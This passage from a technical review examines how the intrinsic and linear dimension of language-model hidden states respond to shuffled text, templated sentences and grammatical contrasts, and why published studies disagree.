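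By symmetry, it is D times the average of −p log p for a single probability p. The part of the simplex where p exceeds some value t is a smaller copy of the whole, shrunk by a factor of 1 − t in each of its D − 1 dimensions. So the chance that p exceeds t is (1 − t)^(D−1). Integrating with this distribution gives the average of any power of p:

E[p^s] = (D − 1)! / [(s + 1)(s + 2)…(s + D − 1)].

For s = 1 this is 1/D, as it should be for D probabilities that add up to 1. Differentiating p^s with respect to s gives p^s·log p, so differentiating both sides and then setting s = 1 gives

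E[p log p] = −(1/D)·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D).

Multiplying by −D gives the average entropy:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D = H_D − 1,

where H_D = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/D is the harmonic number.

With natural logarithms, the average entropy is 1.93 nats for D = 10 and 3.28 nats for D = 40. For large D it is close to log D − 0.42, so each doubling of D adds about 0.69 nats. This is why Viswanathan and colleagues correlate surprisal with the logarithm of the dimension.

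In their other case, D tokens have logits drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and every other token has probability zero. Numerical integration again gives an average entropy of about log D, because the D tokens always have nearly equal probabilities. Logits that differ by at most 1 can't make one token more than about 2.7 times as likely as another.

In both cases, though, D is the number of tokens that could come next and also sets the dimension of the cloud. For real logits these are separate quantities. Every entry in the vocabulary gets some probability, and the number of plausible next tokens need not match the number of directions in which the logits vary across a prompt.

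The entropy can change while the estimated dimension stays the same. Multiplying all the logits by 10 scales every distance between points by the same factor, so the ratios that GRIDE uses don't change, and neither does the estimated dimension. But the softmax now puts most of the probability on the top token, so the entropy falls. Multiplying by 0.1 also preserves the dimension, but it makes the probabilities more even, so the entropy rises. Adding a large constant to the logit of one particular token at every position shifts the whole cloud of points without changing its shape, and pushes the entropy towards zero.

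Entropy therefore depends on the cloud's position and size as well as its dimension. In the earlier version of the paper, Viswanathan and colleagues aim to show that the correlation is a fundamental property of the softmax, but these examples rule that out. They acknowledge that their formula might not hold for clouds of other shapes. The correlation of 0.6 was measured on the logits of a trained model given ordinary documents, and the simplified cases make it plausible but don't explain it.

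### Prompt entropy under repetition, randomness and length

*Does Representation Matter?* and *Layer by Layer*, both from the same research group, also describe what happens to a prompt's tokens when the input becomes extreme. They use prompt entropy, which is different from both intrinsic dimension and the entropy of a prediction.

To compute it, put the N hidden states of a prompt at one layer into the rows of a matrix Z, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of ZZᵀ. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares qᵢ that add up to 1, and prompt entropy is

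S = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

Prompt entropy is 0 if all the hidden states lie along one line. It reaches its maximum, log N, if they are equally long and all at right angles to one another. *Layer by Layer* also gives a more general formula with an adjustable parameter, α. When α = 2, the exponential of the entropy is 1/Σqᵢ², which is the participation ratio of the hidden states computed without subtracting their mean. Prompt entropy is therefore related to linear dimension, and it does not use nearest neighbours.

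Prompt entropy and intrinsic dimension can diverge even on ordinary text. In the Pythia models, prompt entropy on Wikipedia articles dips in the middle layers, more so in larger models, while the intrinsic dimension of prompt-level clouds peaks in the early to middle layers. If a few directions hold most of the variance, prompt entropy will be low, but neighbouring tokens can still differ along many weaker directions, which keeps the intrinsic dimension high.

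The researchers tested three kinds of extreme input on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. For repetition, they took 1,000 WikiText prompts and replaced each token, with probability p, by a token from the same prompt. In their example, a sentence about the first gold dollars gradually fills up with the word "Mint". As p increased, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the model detects the repetition and discards redundant information. Part of the fall is automatic, since copies of a token start with the same vector and add no new directions. But this would lower the entropy from the first layer, so it doesn't explain why the fall is sharpest in the middle layers.

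Mixing uniformly random tokens into the prompt raised prompt entropy mainly in the first few layers. In the word-replacement experiment on Llama, intrinsic dimension also rose strongly in later layers, 19 to 29 of 32. Random words therefore raise both measures, but not at the same depths. The experiments used different models and corruption methods, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it's another reason not to use one measure as a stand-in for the other.

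To test the effect of length, the researchers made prompts of uniformly random tokens. Longer prompts had higher entropy, as expected, since the maximum is log N, which rises from 2.8 nats at 16 tokens to 6.2 at 512. The researchers report that entropy still grew after normalisation, but less than in proportion to length, and conclude that each additional token adds less variety. They don't plot the normalised values. Because the tokens were random, the test also can't show what happens as an ordinary document gets longer and its later sentences build on the earlier ones.

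They also tracked the prompt entropy of random 512-token prompts over Pythia's training. Early on, it was the same at every layer. Later it fell, mostly near the final layers. With ordinary text, training lowered prompt entropy most in the middle layers, so the dip there seems to depend on the text being structured.

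## Why the two shuffling results point in opposite directions

Cheng and colleagues lowered the peak by shuffling a corpus, and Viswanathan and colleagues raised it by shuffling a prompt. The models can't explain the disagreement, because all four that Viswanathan and colleagues used also appear in the corpus study. Both groups also relied mainly on GRIDE. These are the differences that remain:

| | Corpus shuffle | Prompt shuffle |
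| --- | --- | --- |
| Points in the cloud | last token of each of 10,000 texts | every token of one text |
| Length of each text | 20 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Neighbours compared | k-th and 2k-th, with k from 8 to 256 | 2nd and 4th |
| Source of the shuffled tokens | anywhere in the corpus | the same document |
| Effect on the peak | lower | higher |

### Ruling out the smaller differences

Viswanathan and colleagues built both kinds of cloud from their 2,244 Pile documents, using Llama. For the dataset-level clouds, they cut a 20-token window from the middle of each document and kept the hidden state of the window's last token. They shuffled the text by permuting the 20 tokens within each window. In these clouds, ordinary text had the more prominent peak, as in the corpus study. In the prompt-level clouds, shuffled text had the higher peak.

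This comparison rules out the choice of documents and the mixing of words across documents as causes, since no token left its own document. The number of points is also an unlikely cause, because the peak fell with 2,244 points as it had with 10,000. Using too few points does distort the estimates. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, found that estimates for one layer of OPT kept rising until the cloud had about 10,000 points. But estimates that are too low, especially where the dimension is high, would narrow the gap between ordinary and shuffled text rather than create one. The main weakness is that Viswanathan and colleagues describe the comparison only qualitatively, so the size of the fall is unknown.

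Scale can't explain the disagreement either. If small neighbourhoods caused the rise, TwoNN should also show a rise on a dataset-level cloud, but Lee and colleagues found a fall when they used it on their constructed sentences. In prompt-level clouds, the rise persists with wider neighbourhoods. One estimator that Viswanathan and colleagues tried uses 20 neighbours, or about 2% of the cloud, compared with about 0.6% in many of the corpus estimates. The two designs therefore cover overlapping ranges of scale but still give opposite results.

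Length is harder to rule out because a prompt-level cloud has only one point per token, and 20 points are far too few for an estimate. Some evidence suggests that length matters little. Cheng and colleagues got similar profiles with 128 tokens, but apparently only on ordinary text. Across the datasets in Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni's study, most of which were also ordinary text, the average length of a text barely correlated with the dimension (0.15, not significant).

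*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) treats each token in 128-token WikiText passages as a point. Replacing a large share of the tokens with random ones raised the TwoNN estimate in GPT-2, so disrupting a text can raise the dimension of a cloud of tokens even when the context is shorter than 1,024 tokens. Unlike shuffling, however, random replacement also adds variety to the tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues also looked for each token's neighbours within a batch, which may have contained other passages.

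### A dataset-level cloud in which the dimension rose

The cloud is therefore the leading explanation, but it doesn't always determine whether shuffling raises or lowers the intrinsic dimension. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni permuted the tokens within each WikiText passage, kept the last token of each, and found that the dimension rose. It rose in all three sizes of OPT they tested and under nearly all their estimators, including TwoNN. The exceptions were principal component analysis and a method based on how easily points can be separated, which gave the same dimension before and after. The later corpus study, in which shuffling removed the peak, also used OPT 6.7B and WikiText.

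Several differences in design could explain this. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni used passages of varying lengths, up to the longest input the model accepts, while the later study used 20 tokens throughout. Their main estimator used only ten neighbours in a cloud of up to 50,000 points, so noise could matter a great deal. Most importantly, they reported the highest dimension found at any layer. Most of their profiles were fairly flat, without the early peak of the later study, so the maximum could have come from any depth. A higher maximum therefore doesn't imply a higher middle-layer peak.

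Shuffling may also have made the last tokens more varied. If the passages were whole paragraphs, most would end in a full stop, so their last tokens would start from nearly the same vector. After a permutation, the last token could be any word in the paragraph, so these vectors would vary more even before the first layer. The 20-token sequences avoid this problem because they can end anywhere in a sentence.

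This can't be the full explanation, though. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni also made a "swapped" version in which they replaced every token type throughout with another, so that each "the" might become "copper". Every full stop would become the same token, so the last tokens would stay as uniform as before. Yet swapping raised the dimension more than permuting did. Swapping also replaces common words with mostly rare ones, so it doesn't test the effect of disorder alone.

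The safest conclusion is that, when intrinsic dimension is measured layer by layer, shuffling has opposite effects on 20-token texts and single long prompts because the types of point cloud differ. For last-token clouds of long texts, it is uncertain whether shuffling raises or lowers the dimension.

### The explanation in terms of shared meaning

Viswanathan and colleagues start from an earlier finding that representations with shared meaning have a lower intrinsic dimension. The tokens of a coherent prompt are about the same thing, so their cloud has a low dimension. Shuffling destroys some of that shared meaning, which raises the dimension. They argue that dataset-level clouds have a dimension of about 40, compared with about 10 for prompts, because last tokens from separate texts share little meaning to begin with.

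So far, less shared meaning has gone with a higher dimension. But the paper uses the same cause to explain why the dimension of the dataset-level cloud falls, saying that the last tokens of shuffled texts are less likely to share meaning, "leading to a lower intrinsic dimension".

They also argue from the correlation with surprisal that an ordinary prompt has a lower peak than a shuffled one because the model predicts it better. This fits the prompt-level result but not the result for 20-token texts, where shuffling also makes the text harder to predict but lowers the peak.

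The explanation does not distinguish between how much the model can infer from a text and how much of that information varies from point to point. A feature that is the same at every point adds nothing to the dimension of the point cloud, however much computation it took.

### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose that a middle-layer hidden state combines information about the token itself, which varies in 6 independent directions, with features the model has computed from the context. These features might include the topic, the tone, when events take place, and the kind of word that should come next. Suppose also that each feature varies smoothly and independently of the others.

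Across coherent texts, 30 of these features differ, because the model can infer a lot about each text, such as that one is a cheerful recipe and another a gloomy court report. Within a single coherent document, most of the 30 stay almost constant. The topic and tone of a court report hardly change from one word to the next, so perhaps only 5 features, such as position in the sentence, vary.

In shuffled text, the model can compute less because there is no grammar to analyse and no argument to follow. But the little it computes is unstable. At each position the preceding words suggest a different half-formed phrase, so the features change from token to token. Say that 10 of them vary, whether the tokens come from one shuffled document or from many shuffled texts. Then the dimensions are:

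| Cloud | Ordinary text | Shuffled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One point per text | 6 + 30 = 36 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| One point per token of a document | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

Shuffling lowers the dimension in the top row and raises it in the bottom row. The same happens with any numbers for which more features vary in shuffled text than within a coherent document, but fewer than across coherent texts.

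I chose the numbers to give the right signs, so the signs are not evidence for the account. The testable part is its prediction, in the right-hand column, that the two shuffled clouds have about the same dimension. The dimensions shouldn't match exactly, because a shuffled document keeps its vocabulary and its tokens still share a rough topic. The left-hand column resembles the rough figures of 40 and 10 that Viswanathan and colleagues give, although those come from clouds of different sizes.

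A feature with only two values, such as singular or plural, splits a cloud of points into two clumps without adding a direction within either. It would affect an estimate of intrinsic dimension only if a point's neighbours included points from both clumps, which depends on the scale of the estimate.

The account could also fit the rise that Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found. If the ordinary passages end in the same token, they lose most of the 6 directions that come from the token itself, while the permuted passages keep them. A long permuted passage still contains enough words for the model to identify its topic, so more than 10 features might vary across passages. Because the account can fit either a rise or a fall, it needs an independent test.

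### Correlations with surprisal

One might hope to settle the sign by correlating dimension with surprisal, but the published correlations range from clearly positive to weakly negative:

| Each observation | Dimension used | Spearman correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dataset, in OPT 6.7B | highest over layers, simplex-based estimator | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| A dataset, in OPT 6.7B | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
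| A pair of model and corpus | highest over layers, GRIDE at larger scales | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| A prompt, in OPT 6.7B | one layer, 1st and 2nd neighbours | 0.69 | below 0.01 |
| A prompt, in OPT 6.7B | one layer, 4th and 8th neighbours | 0.73 | below 0.01 |

The observations in these rows are of different kinds. The correlation of 0.51 comes from Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, who list 28 datasets, including tweets, film reviews, news, French Wikipedia, Java code and text generated by OPT itself. Each dataset contributes one dimension and one average perplexity. Six of the 28 are disrupted versions of other datasets. The three disrupted versions of WikiText have both a higher perplexity and a higher dimension than the original, which raises the correlation. The correlation was also positive in the smaller OPT models, at 0.66 for 350 million parameters and 0.49 for 1.3 billion.

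The correlation of 0.13 that Viswanathan and colleagues list for TwoNN in their summary of the dataset-level results is indistinguishable from zero, so the positive result depends on the estimator. The number of different tokens in a dataset also correlated with its dimension, almost as strongly as perplexity did (0.50), but didn't correlate positively with perplexity. A dataset can therefore have a high dimension because its vocabulary is large, even if the model predicts it well.

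Cheng and colleagues found the negative correlation across fifteen combinations of model and corpus. Pooling models brings in differences unrelated to the input, such as the generally high dimensions of Pythia and OPT. BookCorpus has the lowest peaks, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because it consists entirely of lower-cased novels and so is the least like the models' training data. If the models also predict it worst, this one corpus could produce much of the negative correlation.

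The prompt-level values are the easiest to interpret because they come from one model and 2,244 separate documents, but even here predictability isn't the only influence. Chan and colleagues used a method called HotFlip to replace tokens in GPT-2's input with ones chosen to make the text as hard to predict as possible. Random tokens in the same positions raised both the average surprisal and the dimension less. When the target was to replace 30% of the tokens, surprisal was 11.0 nats under HotFlip and 8.5 with random tokens. Because both methods changed the same positions, this supports a link between surprisal and dimension.

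Misspellings weaken the link between surprisal and dimension. Typing errors in 30% of the characters raised GPT-2's surprisal from 3.9 to 7.2 nats, but high error rates lowered the dimension in its early layers, possibly because the tokenizer breaks misspelled words into short, common fragments, so the cloud starts with less variety. In Qwen2.5, another family of language models, the dimension rose in the early layers, so the effect also depends on the model or its tokenizer.

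In each of the three studies that shuffled text, the correlation with surprisal has the same sign as the effect of shuffling. Both were positive in Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni and in Viswanathan and colleagues, and both were negative in Cheng and colleagues. Surprisal therefore doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Whatever sets the sign of the shuffling effect in a given study design may also set the sign of the correlation.

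### An experiment that would settle the matter

The two clouds differ in where their points come from and in how much context each point has, and these need to be varied separately. One run on ordinary documents and one on shuffled copies would be enough to give a dataset-level cloud at every length, because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If a model reads 10,000 documents of 1,024 tokens, the states at position 20 are the last-token states of 20-token texts, and those at position 1,024 are the last-token states of the full documents.

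One could give prompt-level clouds a short context by running the model separately for each token of a document, with only that token and the 19 before it as input. Every point would then have the same amount of context and the same position. If shuffling lowered the peak of dataset-level clouds at every length and raised the peak of prompt-level clouds even with 20 tokens of context, the type of cloud would explain the opposite results. If the direction of the effect changed with length, length would explain them.

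A further test would move gradually from one cloud to the other while keeping 1,024 points. The cloud could contain one token from each of 1,024 documents, then 4 from each of 256, then 16 from each of 64, and so on until all the tokens came from one document. The estimates should use the same neighbours in every cloud and be repeated at several scales, with many random choices of documents.

If the illustration above is roughly right, the peak for ordinary text should fall steadily as the points come from fewer documents, while the peak for shuffled text should stay about the same. The two curves would then cross at a point where shuffling has no effect. If the peak for shuffled text moved as much as the peak for ordinary text, the explanation based on varying features would be wrong, even if the direction of shuffling's effect matched the published results at both extremes.

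## Sentences built to vary in known ways

Shuffling a text changes several of its properties at once. Researchers can change fewer at a time by generating sentences with a known number of varying words or a known grammatical difference. Two studies have done this, both using dataset-level clouds.

### A template with a known number of choices

Lee and colleagues filled each slot in a 17-word template with a word from its own list of 50. One possible sentence is "The brilliant Danish plumber feeds the tiny fluffy orange fox then comforts the tall reliable Nepalese botanist." Only "the" and "then" are the same in every sentence. Lee and colleagues count 12 slots, although the template they print has 13.

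In the basic version, every word is drawn independently, which gives 12 free choices per sentence. Tying k neighbouring slots together reduces that number, because the word in one slot then determines the others in its group. If the colour and animal slots form a pair, every dog might be red and every cat blue. Tying the slots in twos, threes or fours leaves six, four or three free choices. Each word still appears equally often, but with groups of four the number of possible sentences drops from 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, to 50³, or 125,000.

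They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each version of the template, they generated five sets of 10,000 sentences and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer. They measured intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, and linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Both measures were higher at every layer when the template had more free choices.

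This result alone is weak evidence about what the models have learned. A model processes each sentence separately, so it can't detect that every dog in the set is red. Tying slots changes only which sentences are in the cloud, and a cloud built from fewer independent choices should have a lower dimension in almost any network. Pythia showed the same ordering at the start of training.

In the trained Pythia models, the intrinsic dimension was about 25 higher with 12 free choices than with three, so each extra choice added nearly three dimensions on average, rather than one. This is plausible because a single word can change several features at once. Replacing "fox" with "shark" changes the animal's habitat, size and diet, and perhaps how strange it is for a plumber to feed it.

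Strictly speaking, the true dimension of all these clouds is zero. Schulte points out that a model's vocabulary is finite, so the texts it can read produce separate points in its hidden layers, not a continuous surface. Lee and colleagues accept this and treat the estimate as the dimension the cloud would have if its points came from such a surface.

### Intrinsic and linear dimension move in opposite directions

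Lee and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence. This preserves the ties between words, so a sentence that contains "dog" still contains "red". Shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension, as it does for a corpus. The values fell into a narrow range, with only small differences between the versions of the template, while the linear dimension rose.

Across the Pythia models, the intrinsic dimension stayed low regardless of how many coordinates the hidden states had, while the linear dimension grew in proportion to that number. With 12 free choices, each additional coordinate added about 0.46 to the linear dimension for intact sentences and 0.62 for shuffled ones, so shuffling raises the linear dimension more in larger models.

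Shuffling also changes the last word, which could explain part of both effects. Intact sentences end in one of 50 professions, so each profession ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences. A shuffled sentence can end in any of its 17 words. About a quarter of shuffled sentences end in "the" or "then", and each word from the lists ends only about 12 sentences. If hidden states with the same last word lie close together, those of the shuffled sentences would mostly form hundreds of small clumps. Clumps scattered in many directions would raise the component count, but a dozen points per clump would be too few for TwoNN to detect a high dimension.

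The class of the last word may matter too. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) found that intrinsic dimension rose and fell in earlier layers for closed-class words, such as "the" and "that", than for open-class words, such as nouns and verbs. Shuffled sentences can end in a word of either class, whereas intact ones always end in a noun.

A cleaner test would keep the last word in place and shuffle the other sixteen. Without that test, the fall in intrinsic dimension is better supported than the rise in linear dimension. Cheng and colleagues also found a fall when the mix of last tokens was unchanged, while Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found no rise in their linear estimate.

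### Compressed size as a measure of surface complexity

Lee and colleagues then asked whether either kind of dimension follows the surface complexity of a text, which is the variety of its word sequences regardless of what they mean. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. No algorithm can compute it in general, so they compressed each set of sentences with gzip and used the size of the compressed file.

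Gzip saves space by replacing a string that occurred recently with a short reference to the earlier copy. Tying slots makes the same phrases recur, so the compressed file is smaller, while shuffling breaks the phrases up and makes it larger. Because gzip doesn't take meaning into account, a shuffled set counts as more complex than the intact set it came from.

They correlated the compressed size with each dimension, averaged over a model's layers:

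| Model | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 14M | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 70M | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.36 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 1.00 |

None of the correlations between intrinsic dimension and compressed size is statistically significant, but the linear dimension follows compressed size closely in most models. The clearest exception is the 160-million-parameter Pythia. On shuffled text, a few coordinates of its hidden states take such large values that fewer than 50 components account for 99% of the variance in the middle layers. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the problem, but Lee and colleagues kept 99% so that they could compare models.

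An appendix repeats the calculation for the same sentence length, but some values differ. For example, the correlation for linear dimension in Pythia 70M is 0.98 instead of 0.47, and the correlation for intrinsic dimension in Pythia 6.9B is 0.48 instead of 0.01. The general pattern is the same, but the individual values are not very reliable.

A correlation near zero also doesn't mean that intrinsic dimension ignores surface complexity. It can arise when two strong effects cancel. Spearman's correlation for n items is

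1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Take the eight sets that come from four versions of the template, each intact and shuffled. Suppose that all four shuffled sets have larger compressed files than all four intact ones, and that within each group the file grows with the number of free choices. Suppose also that the intrinsic dimension grows with the number of choices within each group, but that the shuffled sets all fall between the intact set with three choices and the intact set with four:

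| Set | Rank by compressed size | Rank by intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact, 3 choices | 1 | 1 |
| Intact, 4 choices | 2 | 6 |
| Intact, 6 choices | 3 | 7 |
| Intact, 12 choices | 4 | 8 |
| Shuffled, 3 choices | 5 | 2 |
| Shuffled, 4 choices | 6 | 3 |
| Shuffled, 6 choices | 7 | 4 |
| Shuffled, 12 choices | 8 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 84, so the correlation is 1 − 504/504 = 0, even though the two rankings agree perfectly within each group. The example is hypothetical, but it matches the general pattern Lee and colleagues describe, in which intrinsic dimension increases with the number of free choices in both intact and shuffled text, and shuffling lowers it.

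Pooling sentences of several lengths raised the correlation between intrinsic dimension and compressed size to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the three models plotted, and it was significant in each. Some of this correlation must come from length, since longer sentences increase both quantities. For linear dimension, the pooled correlation was at least 0.9. Linear dimension therefore follows compressed size much more closely than intrinsic dimension does, but intrinsic dimension isn't independent of compressed size.

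### When the collapse appears in training

Lee and colleagues used Pythia's intermediate checkpoints to follow the 410-million, 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models through training. At the start, the number of free choices affected the intrinsic dimension of both intact and shuffled sentences. By about step 1,000, the gap in intrinsic dimension between the shuffled sets with 12 and three choices had almost closed. The gap between the intact sets later settled at about 25. The corresponding gap in linear dimension didn't close.

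Scores on tests of reading comprehension, science and common-sense reasoning also started to rise at about step 1,000. Lee and colleagues infer that the collapse appears when a model learns to extract meaning. On their account, an untrained network passes the variety of its input on to the last token whether or not the words form a sentence. A trained network instead builds features from the relations between words, and shuffled words have few such relations.

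Intrinsic dimension also dipped sharply in the same period, and the values at different layers then moved apart. This dip is weaker evidence that meaning was being learned, because it also occurred on shuffled sentences, on text from the Pile and in the linear dimension. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar early fall in the effective rank, a linear measure, of Pythia and OLMo models. The effective rank then rose as the models' memorisation of short word sequences peaked. They show that these phases can result simply from training a network to predict tokens of very unequal frequency when its hidden states have far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has entries.

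The narrowing gap between the shuffled sets is harder to explain this way, but its timing is only approximate. Pythia's developers published checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, with none in between. A model learns many things between checkpoints, so the coincidence with test scores isn't enough to identify which of them caused the collapse.

Lee and colleagues cite *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The study found that, at one point in training, some of BERT's attention components abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Soon afterwards, BERT abruptly got better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The model's intrinsic dimension, measured with TwoNN, fell for most of training but rose briefly between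 these two events.

Chen and colleagues also added a penalty that discouraged attention between grammatically related words, and BERT didn't acquire the grammatical abilities. This is good evidence that the attention pattern is necessary for grammar in BERT. They only observed the dimension, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a change in dimension contributes to learning grammar.

### Does intrinsic dimension track meaning and linear dimension form?

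Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects how words combine into meaning, while linear dimension reflects the words' superficial variety. They borrow an explanation from earlier work on predictive learning. To predict well, a network must represent a wide range of inputs, which spreads its representations over many linear directions. It must also extract the few features that help with prediction, which confines those representations to a surface of low intrinsic dimension.

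The evidence that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning is suggestive. Shuffled sentences have higher surface complexity and lower intrinsic dimension, and the difference depends on training. But the template's sentences are literal, so changing the wording always changes the meaning. Only shuffling separates form from meaning, and it also removes grammar and predictability. The experiment therefore supports the claim that intrinsic dimension depends on the model being able to combine words, but doesn't show that meaning is the reason.

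The claim about linear dimension relies on the component count. Lee and colleagues also calculated the participation ratio but chose not to interpret it, because for intact sentences it was lower than the TwoNN estimate, and a flat space can't have fewer dimensions than a cloud of points it contains. They suggest that the directions counted by the participation ratio held only 60% to 80% of the variance, too little to contain the cloud.

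Schulte suggests instead that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the distances from a last-token hidden state to its near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts over the early layers, so the ratios between those distances get closer to 1 and the estimated dimension rises. Schulte also measured an eigenvalue entropy, like prompt entropy but for dataset-level clouds, and it rose and fell with depth much as the intrinsic dimension did.

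On that view, intrinsic and linear dimension should rise and fall together, but shuffling moves them in opposite directions. The two findings could still be compatible. Schulte compared layers using one kind of text, while Lee and colleagues compared kinds of text at the same layer. They also used different linear measures. Shuffling might concentrate most of the variance in a few directions, which would lower the entropy, and spread the rest over more directions, which would raise the component count. Measuring the entropy for the intact and shuffled template sentences would test this.

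### Pairs of sentences that differ in grammar

The template varies how many words change freely but uses the same grammar throughout. The experiments in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* do the reverse for two of their three contrasts, keeping almost all the words and changing the grammar. The researchers used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen), last-token hidden states and TwoNN. These are the three contrasts, with a coordination pair made up to fit their pattern:

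| Contrast | Simpler sentence | More complex sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination and subordination | Sarah is dreaming and the gardeners are doubting and Michael is writing and the programmer is sleeping. | Sarah is dreaming that the gardeners are doubting that Michael is writing that the programmer is sleeping. |
| Right-branching and centre-embedding | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting. | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting. |
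| Clear and ambiguous attachment | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold. | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold. |

Coordination joins clauses side by side, while subordination nests each clause inside the one before. A centre-embedded clause separates a subject ("the potters") from its verb ("were waiting"), which makes the sentence harder for people to process. In the last pair, if the other person is a boy, only the mother can have given birth, but if the other person is a friend, either could have.

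The researchers generated 50,000 pairs for each of the first two contrasts and split them into five sets of 10,000. For the attachment contrast, they had 10,880 pairs in five sets of 2,176. The more complex sentences were, on average, harder for all six models to predict. In Llama, for example, subordination raised the average surprisal from 5.39 to 5.65 nats per token, centre-embedding from 7.74 to 7.98, and ambiguity from 6.07 to 6.11.

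### Where the pairs separate

The more complex sentences generally had a higher intrinsic dimension, but the layers where this happened depended on the contrast. To compare layers across models, the researchers first located where each model's peak in intrinsic dimension begins and ends on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Coordinated and subordinated sentences had nearly the same intrinsic dimension in the early layers. Subordinated sentences began to have a higher dimension within the ordinary-text peak or just before it, except in Qwen, where this happened considerably earlier, and the difference lasted through the remaining layers. It was clearest in sentences with four clauses, the longest tested. Sentences joined with "or" instead of "and" also had a lower dimension than those with "that", so the result doesn't depend on the word "and". In every model but Pythia, sentences with "or" had a higher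 dimension than those with "and", perhaps because "or" presents alternatives rather than a single state of affairs.

The two versions of a sentence contain the same nouns and verbs, so they have the same number of free choices. The difference in dimension must therefore come from how the network combines the words. Tying slots in the template experiment could not show this.

Centre-embedded sentences had a higher dimension than right-branching ones in the layers before the peak for ordinary text. After the peak, the difference disappeared or reversed, with right-branching sentences higher in four of the six models. In Pythia, the early difference lasted a little beyond the peak.

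The researchers suggest that the reversal occurs because a right-branching sentence ends inside its nested clause. Subordination also raised the dimension in the later layers when the last word was in a nested clause. To test this explanation, they compared the centre-embedded sentences with ones like "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which end outside the nested clause. These comparison sentences had a lower dimension than the centre-embedded ones and showed no reversal after the peak.

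This check supports the explanation but has flaws. The new sentences end in a noun instead of a verb, so the last word's part of speech changes along with its position in the structure. The researchers also swapped nouns without adjusting the verbs, and three of the five printed examples contain agreement errors, such as "The blacksmith that were relaxing". These errors could affect the dimension too.

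The early difference between centre-embedded and right-branching sentences also complicates the claim that intrinsic dimension tracks meaning, because the two sentences about the potters describe the same events with a different emphasis. Predictability alone doesn't explain the pattern either. In Llama, subordination and centre-embedding raised surprisal by almost the same amount (0.26 and 0.24 nats) but raised the dimension in different layers.

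Ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher dimension than clear ones across the layers, with no obvious connection to the ordinary-text peak. The researchers suggest that the models may keep both readings open until the end of the sentence. This comparison is less tightly controlled than the other two because the last word can be a noun, adverb or adjective, rather than always a verb ending in "-ing". The endings match within each pair, so they don't bias the difference between clear and ambiguous sentences. But they can change the shape of both profiles, so it isn't safe to compare these profiles with those for the other contrasts.

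The nouns also differ between clear and ambiguous sentences (for example, "boy" and "friend"), so some of the small gap in dimension could come from the words themselves. One check was reassuring. Clear sentences in which the clause can refer only to the first person mentioned had about the same dimension as those in which it refers to the second.

### Similarity and layer removal

Two clouds can have the same dimension but arrange their points differently, so the researchers also compared the neighbourhoods of paired sentences. They used information imbalance. To get the imbalance from cloud A to cloud B, take each sentence's nearest neighbour in A and find that neighbour's rank among the sentence's neighbours in B. With N sentences, the imbalance is

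Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) · (sum of the N ranks).

If every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B, the ranks are all 1 and the imbalance is 2/N, which is almost zero. If the two clouds are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the imbalance is about 1.

The imbalance between coordinated and subordinated sentences stayed at or below 0.1. With 10,000 sentences, a value of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500. From around the start of the ordinary-text peak, the imbalance grew in five of the six models, and more from coordination to subordination than the reverse. The neighbours of a subordinated sentence therefore predicted its coordinated partner's neighbours better than the reverse. In Qwen, the imbalance grew about equally in both directions.

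The researchers read this as a sign that the subordinated sentence contains roughly the information in the coordinated one, plus more, such as what Sarah is dreaming. But "Sarah is dreaming that the gardeners are doubting" doesn't imply that any gardeners are doubting, so the coordinated sentence also contains information that the subordinated one lacks. The asymmetry shows that the network represents the two structures differently, but the explanation for it remains tentative.

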